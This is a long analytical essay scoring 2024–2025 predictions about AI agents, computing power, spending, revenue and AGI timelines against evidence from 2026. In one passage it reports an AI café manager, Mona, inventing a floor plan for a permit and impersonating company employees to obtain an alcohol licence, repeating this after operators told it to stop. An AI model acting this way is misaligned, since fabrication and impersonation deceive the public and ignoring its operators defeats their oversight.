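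Douglas's prediction of a couple of hours therefore came true on time at either success rate. It is less certain that agents can do a full day's work. By METR's curve, Mythos Preview would finish about two-thirds of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. If Douglas meant eight hours of a junior engineer's work, the tasks would be easier and the success rate higher.

Schulman had made a looser claim in May 2024. He suggested to Patel that within a year or two, a model might carry out a whole coding project from general instructions, writing and testing the files itself, instead of suggesting how to write a single function. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Rob Wiblin describes programmers in December 2025 sharing entire games and apps that Claude had built from one short prompt over 10 or 20 hours. People share their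 successes more than their failures, and building a new game is easier than changing a large existing product. But Schulman said only that models might do it, so his claim was met on time.

### The same agents on real projects

METR's tasks are self-contained, with instructions an outsider can follow and a result a computer can check. But much of an engineer's work depends on knowing a company's code and what colleagues have already tried. The people METR times start without that knowledge, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Wiblin says someone who knew the code well might finish some of these tasks in a tenth of the time.

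OpenAI's figures for its own research show how much difference this makes. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimates how often agents finished real tasks without help:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose steadily, it was about 30% in May, the deadline for Douglas's prediction. By this measure he was wrong, and agents still failed at these tasks more than half the time five months later.

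That standard may be too harsh, because research at a leading AI company is harder than most of what a junior engineer does. The results also varied a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from the same report: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents did worst at programming despite having had the most training in it. A likely reason is that serving code must be fast and fit into a large existing system, and benchmark problems seldom require both.

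OpenAI warned that part of the improvement in agents' success rate may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The rate would rise without any better model if researchers had learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, but it would understate the true improvement if they had grown confident enough to delegate harder work.

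Naam uses this data to argue that charts like METR's are badly misleading. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, agents can handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible requests. He says a projection on METR's scale would be 33 times the OpenAI figure, or nearly nine hours.

Familiarity with the code could explain much of that gap. If an engineer who knows the project works ten times faster, nine hours becomes 54 minutes, which is still more than three times Naam's 16 minutes. The rest could arise because real work is messier than METR's tasks, or because the nine-hour figure is inaccurate. Naam projects that figure from a general index of AI ability because METR has not measured the newest models at that length. He is right that a time horizon should not be read as the length of ordinary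 working task an agent can do. His evidence is weaker as a criticism of METR, which says the same thing on its own page.

OpenAI has also made a claim that sounds much stronger than its agents' success rates. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so it is compatible with agents failing at about two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks, though a human intern with that record would need a great deal of supervision.

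OpenAI's researchers still find the agents very useful. The company asked 28 of them to choose between its newest internal model and a mid-career engineer's help plus a 2024 model, and 27 chose the new model. These are a few employees judging their own company's product, and they are experts who can spot bad work. Even so, their answers suggest an unreliable agent can be more useful than a reliable colleague if it is fast and somebody checks the results.

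Bricken predicted that people would stop asking whether an agent could do a given task and instead ask how to launch 100 agents and check their work. At busy times in October 2026, two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running four or more agents at once. Each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Bricken gave no deadline, so his prediction cannot be scored, but he was right about the direction.

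### Photoshop, flights and taxes

AI agents were poor at using computers when Douglas and Bricken made their predictions about computer use. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. Douglas admitted that he had expected better by then, but called the delay "a sort of temporary lapse".

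He argued that computer use was not fundamentally different from programming. Models could already interpret images and find objects on a screen. Tasks with automatic feedback were only slightly harder to set up for computer use than for programming, and AI companies had put less effort into computer use because code was more valuable. He added that researchers preferred to work on skills they admired in themselves, and respected a model for beating them at competition mathematics but not for being better at spreadsheets.

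Patel worried that computer use in 2025 might be like language models in 2007. Researchers trained a large language model on two trillion words or word fragments that year, but getting to ChatGPT took another decade or more of new methods and computing power. Computer use could likewise look promising in demonstrations and still need an unknown number of discoveries.

Patel then asked whether an agent would be able, in May 2026, to open Photoshop and apply three effects in a row, including some that required selecting a particular photo. "Totally," Douglas said. Patel took this to mean that flight booking would be "totally solved", and Douglas replied, "Yeah, totally."

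These answers give a deadline but no success rate. If Patel was asking whether an agent could make the edit at all, one success would be enough, but a photographer would want it to work nearly every time. It is also unclear whether the agent would have to use Photoshop's menus. An agent that wrote a short program to edit the photo might produce the same picture without showing any skill at computer use.

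"Totally solved" is a higher standard, which most naturally means that a traveller could give an agent their dates and card details and not worry about the result. Bricken himself said that cookie notices and other clutter make the internet "kind of a hostile place" for agents.

Broader evidence suggests that agents were still far from mastering computer use in general. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary desktop software, and in June 2026 the full-completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 was 20.6%. That figure averages many kinds of task, and booking a flight may be easier than most of them, so it does not settle Douglas's claim. METR's coding results do not settle it either. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, including computer use, but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable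 tasks to differ by factors of hundreds or more.

Douglas was more careful about taxes. He did not think an agent would be able to do Patel's taxes by May 2026 "with a high degree of trust", and he said it might well miss something. He did expect it to be able to click through TurboTax, a program Americans use to file their returns, and Bricken expected it to fill in the boxes. Like the Photoshop claim, these predictions could mean that an agent would succeed once or that it would do so reliably.

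Patel then asked whether an agent could do the full job by the end of 2026, which meant searching his inbox, finding a hotel reservation and working out whether the champagne was a business expense. Douglas said it could, "if someone cares about it", meaning that a lab would have to train a model on interpreting the tax code. He had said earlier that one person could solve this kind of problem in a month. Bricken thought the main difficulty was giving the agent access to all of a person's accounts.

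Patel reasonably complained that this was "not a real prediction". If agents still do taxes badly on 31 December 2026, Douglas can say that nobody cared enough. He would be wrong only if a lab made a serious effort and failed, and labs rarely announce such failures. Bricken defended the condition, saying that people do their taxes once a year and find it easier to put up with the job than to build a system for it.

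A month later, Patel (2025) made their forecast sound much firmer than it was. He wrote in a blog post that they expected people to be able to tell an AI "Go do my taxes" by the end of 2026, and that it would gather receipts and invoices, ask about the difficult cases and file the return. He left out Douglas's condition and Douglas's doubts about accuracy, so anyone who scored the blog post instead of the transcript would record a miss much too readily.

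Patel's own forecast in the post is easier to score. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to track down receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices, fill in the form and send it to the tax authority.

He gave three reasons to expect slow progress. An agent might need to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the job properly, so each training attempt would be slow and expensive. The internet had supplied enormous amounts of text for training language models, but no similar record of people using computers. Simple ideas had also taken a long time to work in practice. About two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

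He based his date partly on an analogy with language models. He thought computer use was at the GPT-2 stage, and that an AI would need to reach something like the GPT-4 stage to do his taxes. GPT-4 came four years after GPT-2, and four years from June 2025 is mid-2029. He noted that the field now had far more researchers and computing power, which could justify a somewhat earlier date.

A reader who had worked on AI 2027 replied that they had no serious disagreement with Patel about when an AI could do a week's tax work. The two differed by about four years on later milestones. Patel expected an AI that learns on the job as well as a person to arrive in 2032. The reader expected a comparable milestone, an AI better than any human programmer, in about early 2028, and an intelligence explosion later that year.

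Douglas also made two unconditional predictions for the end of 2026. One was that agents would "absolutely" be able to fill out receipts for company expense reports reliably. Doing this reliably is harder than it sounds, because an agent that handles each receipt correctly 98% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting all the receipts right in a report with 50 of them.

Douglas also expected agents to recognise when they were unsure and ask. In Patel's example, an agent would find an Airbnb booking and ask whether he had been there for work or on holiday. Douglas warned that it would be "somewhat tricky" for agents to do this all the time. In autumn 2026, researchers at OpenAI still found serious mistakes in work that agents had presented as finished. This is some evidence against the prediction, because an agent that knew where it was weak would have pointed out more of those mistakes.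 But Douglas did not say how often an agent had to ask, so the prediction could come true on a lenient reading.

### Karpathy's change of mind

In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that agents did not work yet and would need about a decade. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer," and compared them to a powerful alien tool that someone had handed around. Wiblin calls this a complete reversal, but Karpathy took back only his claim that agents did not work yet, not his estimate that they would need about a decade.

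One of Karpathy's claims was a fair description of agents at the time. The best 80% horizon in August had been 25 minutes, so an engineer who delegated half-hour jobs could expect at least one in five to fail. Claude Opus 4.5 came out the month after the interview, and many programmers thought it was the first model they could trust with a sizeable project. Karpathy acknowledged that his description had become outdated very quickly.

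A small improvement in accuracy can change opinion this suddenly. Suppose an agent has to get all 100 steps of a project right. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes 37% of projects. At 99.5% it finishes 61%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Wiblin thinks something like this happened in late 2025, when errors became rare enough that delegating a well-specified task became quicker than doing it oneself.

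Karpathy's other claim, the ten-year forecast, runs until around October 2035. He did not withdraw it in his December remarks, which were about programming and gave no new date. He can consistently believe that coding agents have become excellent and that an agent able to hold an ordinary job is still years away.

But the improvement in coding agents over those two months weakens the argument for a long wait. Several of Patel's guests that autumn had said that AI could not do significant jobs until researchers solved some major problem, such as getting models to keep learning after training. Wiblin found no progress on any of these problems. Coding agents improved anyway, apparently because companies used more data and computing power and did more reinforcement learning. Either the missing abilities mattered less for programming than the guests believed, or programming is unusually easy to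 learn without them. Tests on messier work can help determine which explanation is right.

### Shops, cafés and other messy work

AI has done about as well on well-defined office tasks as it has at programming. OpenAI's GDPval test uses tasks from 44 professions, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. When OpenAI introduced it in September 2025, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, graders preferred the human's answer over that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. Those later graders were AI systems, and human graders might have rated the model lower.

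AIs do much worse when they have to decide what to do as well as how to do it. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, with the goal of making as much money as it can. Models ended with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. The test's creators think a good human player would make more than $60,000.

The simulation is a doubtful measure of business ability. The best strategy is to persuade suppliers to sell their stock for almost nothing and then sell only high-margin items such as family-sized bags of crisps. Some recent models have earned less because their developers trained them to behave more ethically. But models also fail to work out how the game rewards them, which a sensible human player would do early on.

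The AI Village project gives groups of models real assignments. The models have raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise, attracted 98 newsletter subscribers and organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. A capable person could do all of this, so the results are modest for a project that has run for more than a year. Earlier models often forgot what they were doing and needed people to help them. Newer ones stay on task but spend too much time planning.

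Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has put AI managers in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's manager, Mona, hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband. It also ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no way to cook them, and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering the day's food.

Some of Mona's mistakes were more serious. When it applied for permission to put seats outside, it invented the café's floor plan, whereas an agent of the kind Douglas predicted would have asked someone for the plan. It then pretended to be an Andon Labs employee to get an alcohol licence, and after its operators told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

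The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. It had made $10,378 in sales, so it was spending about $2.50 for every dollar it earned. The San Francisco shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Its manager, Luna, which runs on Claude, handles daily business fairly well but does almost no long-term planning.

The invented floor plan and the impersonation are better evidence of the AI's weakness than its losses, since a competent manager would rarely do either. Most new cafés run by people eventually close too, so losing money does not show that an AI is worse than a person at this job. A fair test would give human managers the same premises and starting balance.

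AA-Briefcase, a test from mid-2026, covers similar ground under more controlled conditions. It gives a model a month's work in a field such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files and people who want different things. Claude Fable 5 had the best results, but it completed everything in only about 3% of tasks. A model can score that low while doing most of the work correctly. If each task had 20 separate requirements, a model that met each one 84% of the time would meet all 20 in about 3% of tasks. Somebody would still have to find and fix the three or so it missed in a typical task.

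In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its time-horizon tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

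Models are improving at messy work, but nobody knows whether the gap between their performance on messy and clean tasks is closing. Wiblin considers this one of the most important open questions for forecasting AI's effect on society. He says it is hard to answer because the two kinds of progress are measured in different units, so there is no good way to tell whether a tenfold rise in a vending machine's final balance is a faster improvement than a doubling of a coding horizon. He would be much more confident that AI was close to doing whole jobs if the Andon Labs businesses began to make a profit against human competitors.

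## Did spending, computing power and revenue grow as predicted?

Spending on AI grew about as fast as Amodei and Aschenbrenner predicted, and the largest data centres grew at almost exactly the rate Aschenbrenner gave. Revenue also grew very quickly. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in more than $100 billion a year, though neither had reached that figure alone. The predictions for 2027 and 2028 look harder to meet.

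| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, Apr 2024 | No gigawatt data centre "next year" | Dec 2025 | Still none in November 2025 | Met on time |
| Zuckerberg, Apr 2024 | Energy limits construction before capital does | None | Six-year waits for gas turbines | Cannot be scored, but probably right |
| Aschenbrenner, Jun 2024 | Largest training cluster reaches 1 GW | Dec 2026 | One site at about 1.04 GW | Met on time, if a whole site counts |
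| Aschenbrenner, Jun 2024 | AI revenue near $100 billion a year, "maybe" | Dec 2026 | About $108 billion a year for two companies | Met on time for the industry |
| Aschenbrenner, Jun 2024 | $1 trillion of AI investment | Dec 2027 | About $725 billion planned by four firms for 2026 | Still open |
| Aschenbrenner, Jun 2024 | Largest training cluster reaches 10 GW | Dec 2028 | Largest planned site is 2.3 GW | Still open, but unlikely |
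| Amodei, Nov 2024 | A few billion dollars in 2025, perhaps over $10 billion in 2026 | Dec 2026 | One site cost about $35 billion | Met on time, for clusters |
| Amodei, Nov 2024 | Ambitions for $100 billion clusters | Dec 2027 | Companies already had them | Met on time |
| Erdil, spring 2025 | OpenAI takes in about $12 billion in 2025 | Dec 2025 | Roughly $12 billion, by estimate | Met on time, or nearly |
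| Besiroglu, Apr 2025 | 40% chance of $100 billion in revenue at OpenAI | None | About $50 billion a year | Cannot be scored |

### The first gigawatt sites

In April 2024, Zuckerberg told Patel that many data centres used 50 or 100 megawatts and that a big one might use 150. Nobody had yet built a one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) data centre, which would use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. He thought somebody would, but said "it's not going to be next year".

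He was right. In November 2025, *AI data centers will need huge amounts of power* (2025), a blog post on Epoch AI's survey of construction sites, described gigawatt data centres as about to appear. A year later, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle, an Amazon site that Anthropic uses, first at about 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2, which xAI built, second at about 946.

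These figures are estimates, based partly on satellite photographs of cooling equipment. About 80% of them should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could easily be a little under a gigawatt. A bigger site may also exist, because the survey covers only about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026).

Zuckerberg's forecast was fairly safe because large sites take years to plan and power. A company hoping to open one in 2025 would have had to start well before he spoke. He told Patel that a gigawatt site was "only a matter of time", but two months later Patel made him sound more doubtful, telling Aschenbrenner that Zuckerberg had compared gigawatt sites to building another Three Gorges Dam.

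### Aschenbrenner's straight line

Aschenbrenner told Patel how he expected the largest training cluster, the group of linked chips that trains a single model, to grow through 2030. He measured its computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The cluster would have 100,000 H100 equivalents and use 100 megawatts in 2024. By 2026 it would have a million, use a gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars. By 2028 it would have 10 million and use 10 gigawatts, and by 2030 it would have 100 million, use 100 gigawatts and cost a trillion dollars.

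Each step is a tenfold increase over two years, or about 3.2 times a year. He got this rate by extending an almost decade-long trend in the computing power used for the largest models. Epoch AI has since found that the record for computing power at one site doubled every seven months from August 2024, which is about 3.3 times a year. The record was 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024, when xAI's Colossus 1 took the lead. At Epoch's rate, it would have reached about 1.3 million by November 2026.

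Aschenbrenner's forecast was very accurate for the size of data centres. However, he was describing training clusters, and said companies would need additional chips to serve customers. It is less clear whether the forecast was accurate for training clusters. As Epoch AI points out, a site can run many jobs at once or have several users, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of New Carlisle is used for any one model.

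The 2028 step looks much too large. Aschenbrenner told Patel in 2024 that "10 GW is happening", but more than two years later, the biggest planned site on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach only about 2.3 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028. The five biggest planned sites add up to 9.1 gigawatts, and they belong to different companies. Aschenbrenner's prediction for computing power is closer, because newer chips do more work per watt. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected Fairwater and Meta's Hyperion site to have 5 million H100 equivalents each, half his figure. Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has begun, so a larger one could still appear.

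Amodei told Fridman in November 2024 that companies were running thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of copies of a model, and that within two to three years clusters would be big enough to run millions. Growth of 3.3 times a year would turn 30,000 copies into about a million in three years, if each copy still needed the same computing power. His deadline is November 2027, so the claim is still open.

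Erdil and Besiroglu didn't say when computing power would reach any given level in their April 2025 interview with Patel. If training runs grew as fast as the record site has, they would reach the pair's limit, a further 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase, between about 2031 and 2033.

### Energy or money?

Zuckerberg expected energy to hold companies back before they decided further investment wasn't worthwhile. Aschenbrenner, in his essays, also treated electricity as a tighter limit than money, but argued that the United States could get around it by burning natural gas. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's May 2026 review of the essays, credits him with seeing this about six months before the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie published its main figures. By then, buyers faced waits of up to six years for the largest gas turbines, and manufacturers had sold all they could make through 2027.

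Funding began to tighten after the energy shortage had begun, as Zuckerberg expected. In December 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cut the size of its latest funding round and lowered its target valuation. The energy shortage did not prevent the first gigawatt site from opening in 2026. Zuckerberg's claim has no clear threshold, because a company can be short of power and still build a great deal.

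### What Amodei's billions measured

Amodei told Fridman that frontier developers were operating at a scale of about $1 billion, give or take a factor of three. He expected "a few billion" in 2025 and said they might go above $10 billion in 2026. He thought that by 2027 they would probably aim to build $100 billion clusters. He did not say whether the figures for the years before 2027 covered training one model, building one cluster or all of a company's spending.

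The cost of an AI model depends heavily on what is counted. Aschenbrenner told Patel that people often put the cost of GPT-4 at $100 million, which was roughly the price of renting the chips for the training run. Building the cluster cost about $500 million. A company's yearly total would differ from both, because it includes experiments and the computing power used to serve customers.

Amodei's figures could refer to the cost of models or of clusters. He described $1 billion as the scale of "the models that exist now or are being trained now", but used the word "clusters" for the $100 billion. If he switched from one to the other, some of the hundredfold rise comes from the switch. However, Fridman had asked about the expense of building bigger data centres, and Amodei answered with what sounded like a single series, so the best reading is that all the figures refer to the cost of a cluster.

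On that reading, Aschenbrenner was right about 2026. In May, Epoch AI put the cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. He may have been too cautious about 2025, because New Carlisle already had 300,000 H100 equivalents in June of that year, three times as many as the cluster he had priced "in the billions".

He was also right if he meant a company's total spending on computing, at least for his own company. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), an article on the company's filing for its stock-market listing, reports that these costs were $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. That implies they rose from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion.

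If he meant the cost of training one model, his forecast cannot be scored, because the leading developers do not publish that figure. Speaking to Patel in February 2026 (*Dario Amodei*), Amodei used $1 billion for one year's model and $10 billion for the next, but he stressed that these were simplified numbers for the sake of argument.

The prediction about $100 billion clusters was much easier to get right than it sounds. Amodei predicted only "ambitions" to build them, and five months earlier Aschenbrenner had mentioned a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning one. Amodei also said he would guess "it actually does happen", but he gave no clear date for that. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater site would cost more than $100 billion, and it now expects the site to be finished in 2028. Colossus 2, the largest site due for completion in 2027, would cost well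 under $100 billion if its price per gigawatt matched New Carlisle's.

Aschenbrenner also told Patel that the world was "very much on track for a $1 trillion of total AI investment by 2027", but didn't say whether he meant in one year or over several years. He probably meant one year, because he had just cited a yearly figure, the chipmaker AMD's forecast of a $400 billion market for AI chips in 2027.

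Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Some of this money goes on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but many other companies and governments are also investing. If Aschenbrenner meant the total over several years, the world has very probably passed $1 trillion already. If he meant one year, the four firms would have to spend about 38% more in 2027 than they first planned for 2026 to reach $1 trillion by themselves. That is a smaller increase than the roughly 77% they first planned for 2026.

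### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

Most public revenue figures for the two companies are run rates, and many come from people whom reporters do not name.

| Date | OpenAI | Who gave the figure | Anthropic | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | Company | $1 billion | Amodei |
| End of 2025 | Over $20 billion | Company | $9 billion to $10 billion | Amodei |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About $50 billion, in September | Company, to investors | $68 billion, the quarter's revenue times four | Company filing |
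| End of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed sources | No figure | |

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had gone from nothing to $100 million in 2023 and had then grown tenfold a year. Anthropic's filing gives a much lower figure for 2025, $4.59 billion, because Amodei was describing run rates at the end of each year. If a run rate grows steadily, revenue over the year is

(end − start) / ln(end / start)

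For growth from $1 billion to $10 billion, this gives $3.9 billion, slightly less than Anthropic reported. His figures therefore hold up, but a listener who mistook them for yearly revenue would have thought the company earned about twice as much as it did.

OpenAI's figures are harder to check. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources on 29 September 2026 as saying that the company's run rate was nearing $70 billion. That figure was probably wrong or measured something else. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that another unnamed source told Bloomberg that OpenAI's quarterly revenue was $10 billion, up nearly 50% from the previous quarter. If revenue grew steadily at that pace, the run rate at the end of September would be about $49 billion, which matches what OpenAI told investors that month. OpenAI calculates its run rate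 by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so it can differ somewhat from a simple multiple of monthly sales.

The November figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, though a source had given Reuters the same figure for September. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is smaller than it looks because the two companies count sales differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report.

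### Was $100 billion a good guess?

Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was a rough calculation. He asked Patel to suppose that revenue reached $10 billion by the end of 2024 and kept doubling every six months, which he said was "not actually that far from $100 billion, maybe by 2026". On those assumptions, revenue would pass $100 billion around August 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion from July to September 2026, an annual rate of about $108 billion. Their revenue had doubled about every five months since the end of 2024, when their combined annual rate was about $7 billion, less than Aschenbrenner supposed. If he meant the whole industry, his forecast came true on time, even allowing for the difference in accounting, because many other companies also sell AI.

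He may have meant one company, because he had been discussing how a big technology firm could pay for its clusters. In that case, the forecast could still come true by the end of December. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 47%, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Another 47% rise would bring it to about $25 billion a quarter, a rate of $100 billion a year.

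The money did not come in the way he had imagined. To show that $100 billion was plausible, he pictured a third of Microsoft Office's 300 million subscribers paying $100 a month for an AI add-on. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT did have about 100 million paying customers by late 2026. But even if all of OpenAI's revenue came from them, each would be paying only about $33 a month, and OpenAI says most of its revenue comes from businesses.

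Erdil's forecast of about $12 billion in revenue for OpenAI in 2025 was also good. The company's run rate rose from $6 billion to just over $20 billion. If growth was steady, the formula above gives revenue close to $12 billion for the year.

Besiroglu told Patel that $100 billion in revenue at OpenAI seemed "pretty kind of likely" and gave it about a 40% chance. He did not say by when, so the claim cannot be scored. He said $100 billion would not change his views much but $500 billion would, and Erdil added that people pay trillions of dollars for oil. Revenue of $100 billion would therefore be weak evidence against long timelines, since at least one speaker with long timelines considered it quite possible.

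In February 2026, Amodei told Patel he found it hard to see how there would not be "trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030". To reach $2 trillion by the end of 2029, the two companies' combined revenue would have to grow about 2.4-fold every year. That is much slower than their recent growth, but from a far larger base.

### When the forecaster is also the buyer

A chief executive's spending forecast is partly a plan. Amodei told Patel that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so companies must have decided much of their 2025 spending by November 2024, when he spoke to Fridman. He also knew Anthropic's budget. He deserves little credit for the 2025 figure and somewhat more for the 2026 one, which also depended on investors continuing to supply money. Aschenbrenner deserves more credit for similar accuracy, because he ran no data centres and extended a public trend.

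Public forecasts can also help bring about the spending they describe. If investors believe the next model will cost $10 billion, a developer can ask for that much without seeming reckless, and chipmakers and power companies have a reason to expand.

Purchases show what a forecaster is willing to bet on. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic began 2026 with a revenue run rate of about $10 billion. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and the company could order computing power to match. But if it did so and revenue came to only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt, so he had chosen to plan for hundreds of billions instead.

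Patel objected that someone who expected "a country of geniuses" in a data centre within one to three years ought to buy far more computing power. Amodei answered that being wrong by a year would destroy the company. This defence is reasonable because a careful buyer has to survive bad outcomes as well as the likely one. A company's orders are therefore better evidence of how much growth it feels safe relying on than of how much it thinks most likely.

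Spending commitments have still become very large. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing, and OpenAI had committed to spend around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's yearly revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover its commitments.

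Revenue is much harder to plan, because customers decide how much to buy. Amodei told Patel that AI companies buy computing power in advance, so they make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it. Anthropic's results fit this description. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue more than doubled. In the third quarter, growth slowed, costs jumped, and it made an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

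OpenAI did worse at predicting its own sales. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, its run rate at the end of November was nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter and had barely moved in two months. If OpenAI can be that wrong about the current quarter with full access to its own accounts, Aschenbrenner's rough revenue estimate, made two years ahead, was more impressive than a correct prediction of spending. He was probably also lucky.

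## How did predicted dates for AGI move?

By the end of 2026, most of the speakers who had revised their AGI dates expected AGI sooner than they had at first, and some of the biggest changes came from people with long timelines. Erdil moved his date more than twenty years earlier. Kokotajlo moved his at least two years later during 2025, then returned to 2027. Legg has kept his at 2028.

Most of these dates are in the future, so nobody can score the predictions yet. The revisions are still useful because they show what each forecaster counted as evidence. They are hard to compare because speakers often changed the event they were predicting as well as the date.

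| Speaker | First estimate | Later estimates | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Nov 2024: "powerful AI" in 2026 or 2027, with a mild delay likely | Early 2025: two to three years away. Feb 2026: one to three years away | About a year later |
| Legg | Oct 2023: AGI, 50% by 2028 | "Minimal AGI", 50% by 2028 | None |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2025: intelligence explosion in 2027 | Jun 2025: 2028. Nov 2026: automated AI research likely in 2027 | Later, then back |
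| Greenblatt | Before 2026: full automation of AI research by end of 2028, about 15% | Spring 2026: just under 30% | Earlier |
| Patel | Jun 2025: AI learns on the job like a person by 2032 | Nov 2026: AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | At least two years earlier |
| Christiano | Oct 2023: Dyson-sphere AI, 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 | Nov 2026: superintelligence within a year, about 33% | Much earlier |
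| Erdil | Nov 2023: any remote job in about 40 years | Spring 2025: about 30 years. Nov 2026: full automation by 2040 | About 23 years earlier |

Aschenbrenner's date of 2027 falls due in December 2027. Chollet shortened his timeline after o3 did well on his puzzles.

### Long timelines came down

In a written debate with Kokotajlo and another forecaster, Ajeya Cotra, in November 2023, Erdil said that AI able to do any remote job was about 40 years away. He recalled that estimate when he and Barnett compared timelines in spring 2025, and said it was now 30 years. By November 2026 he had joined Google DeepMind, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gave his median for full automation as 2040, 23 years earlier than his 2023 figure. The change looks much smaller when measured from his April 2025 interview, in which he and Besiroglu gave dates of about 2040 and 2045.

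Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagree about whether AI can speed up its own development without more chips. In the scenario they debated, AI researchers find increasingly efficient ways to use a fixed amount of computing power, and the field makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil said their timelines were about tenfold apart in 2023, which would put Kokotajlo's at around four years and his own at around 40. The gap has since shrunk from about 36 years to about 13, but the ratio is still roughly tenfold.

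Christiano's forecast for the next few years changed more than Erdil's. In November 2026 he told Patel there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning systems much better than people at almost everything, within a year if developers did not slow down. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. If he still thinks a Dyson sphere could follow AGI within a couple of years, the chance he gives to reaching that point by 2030, which he once put at 15%, must now be at least one in three if nobody slows development.

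Patel's date for on-the-job learning was 2032. He has since set a harder target with an earlier date, predicting that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*). In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) maintained his old objection that the models' weakness at learning makes them less productive.

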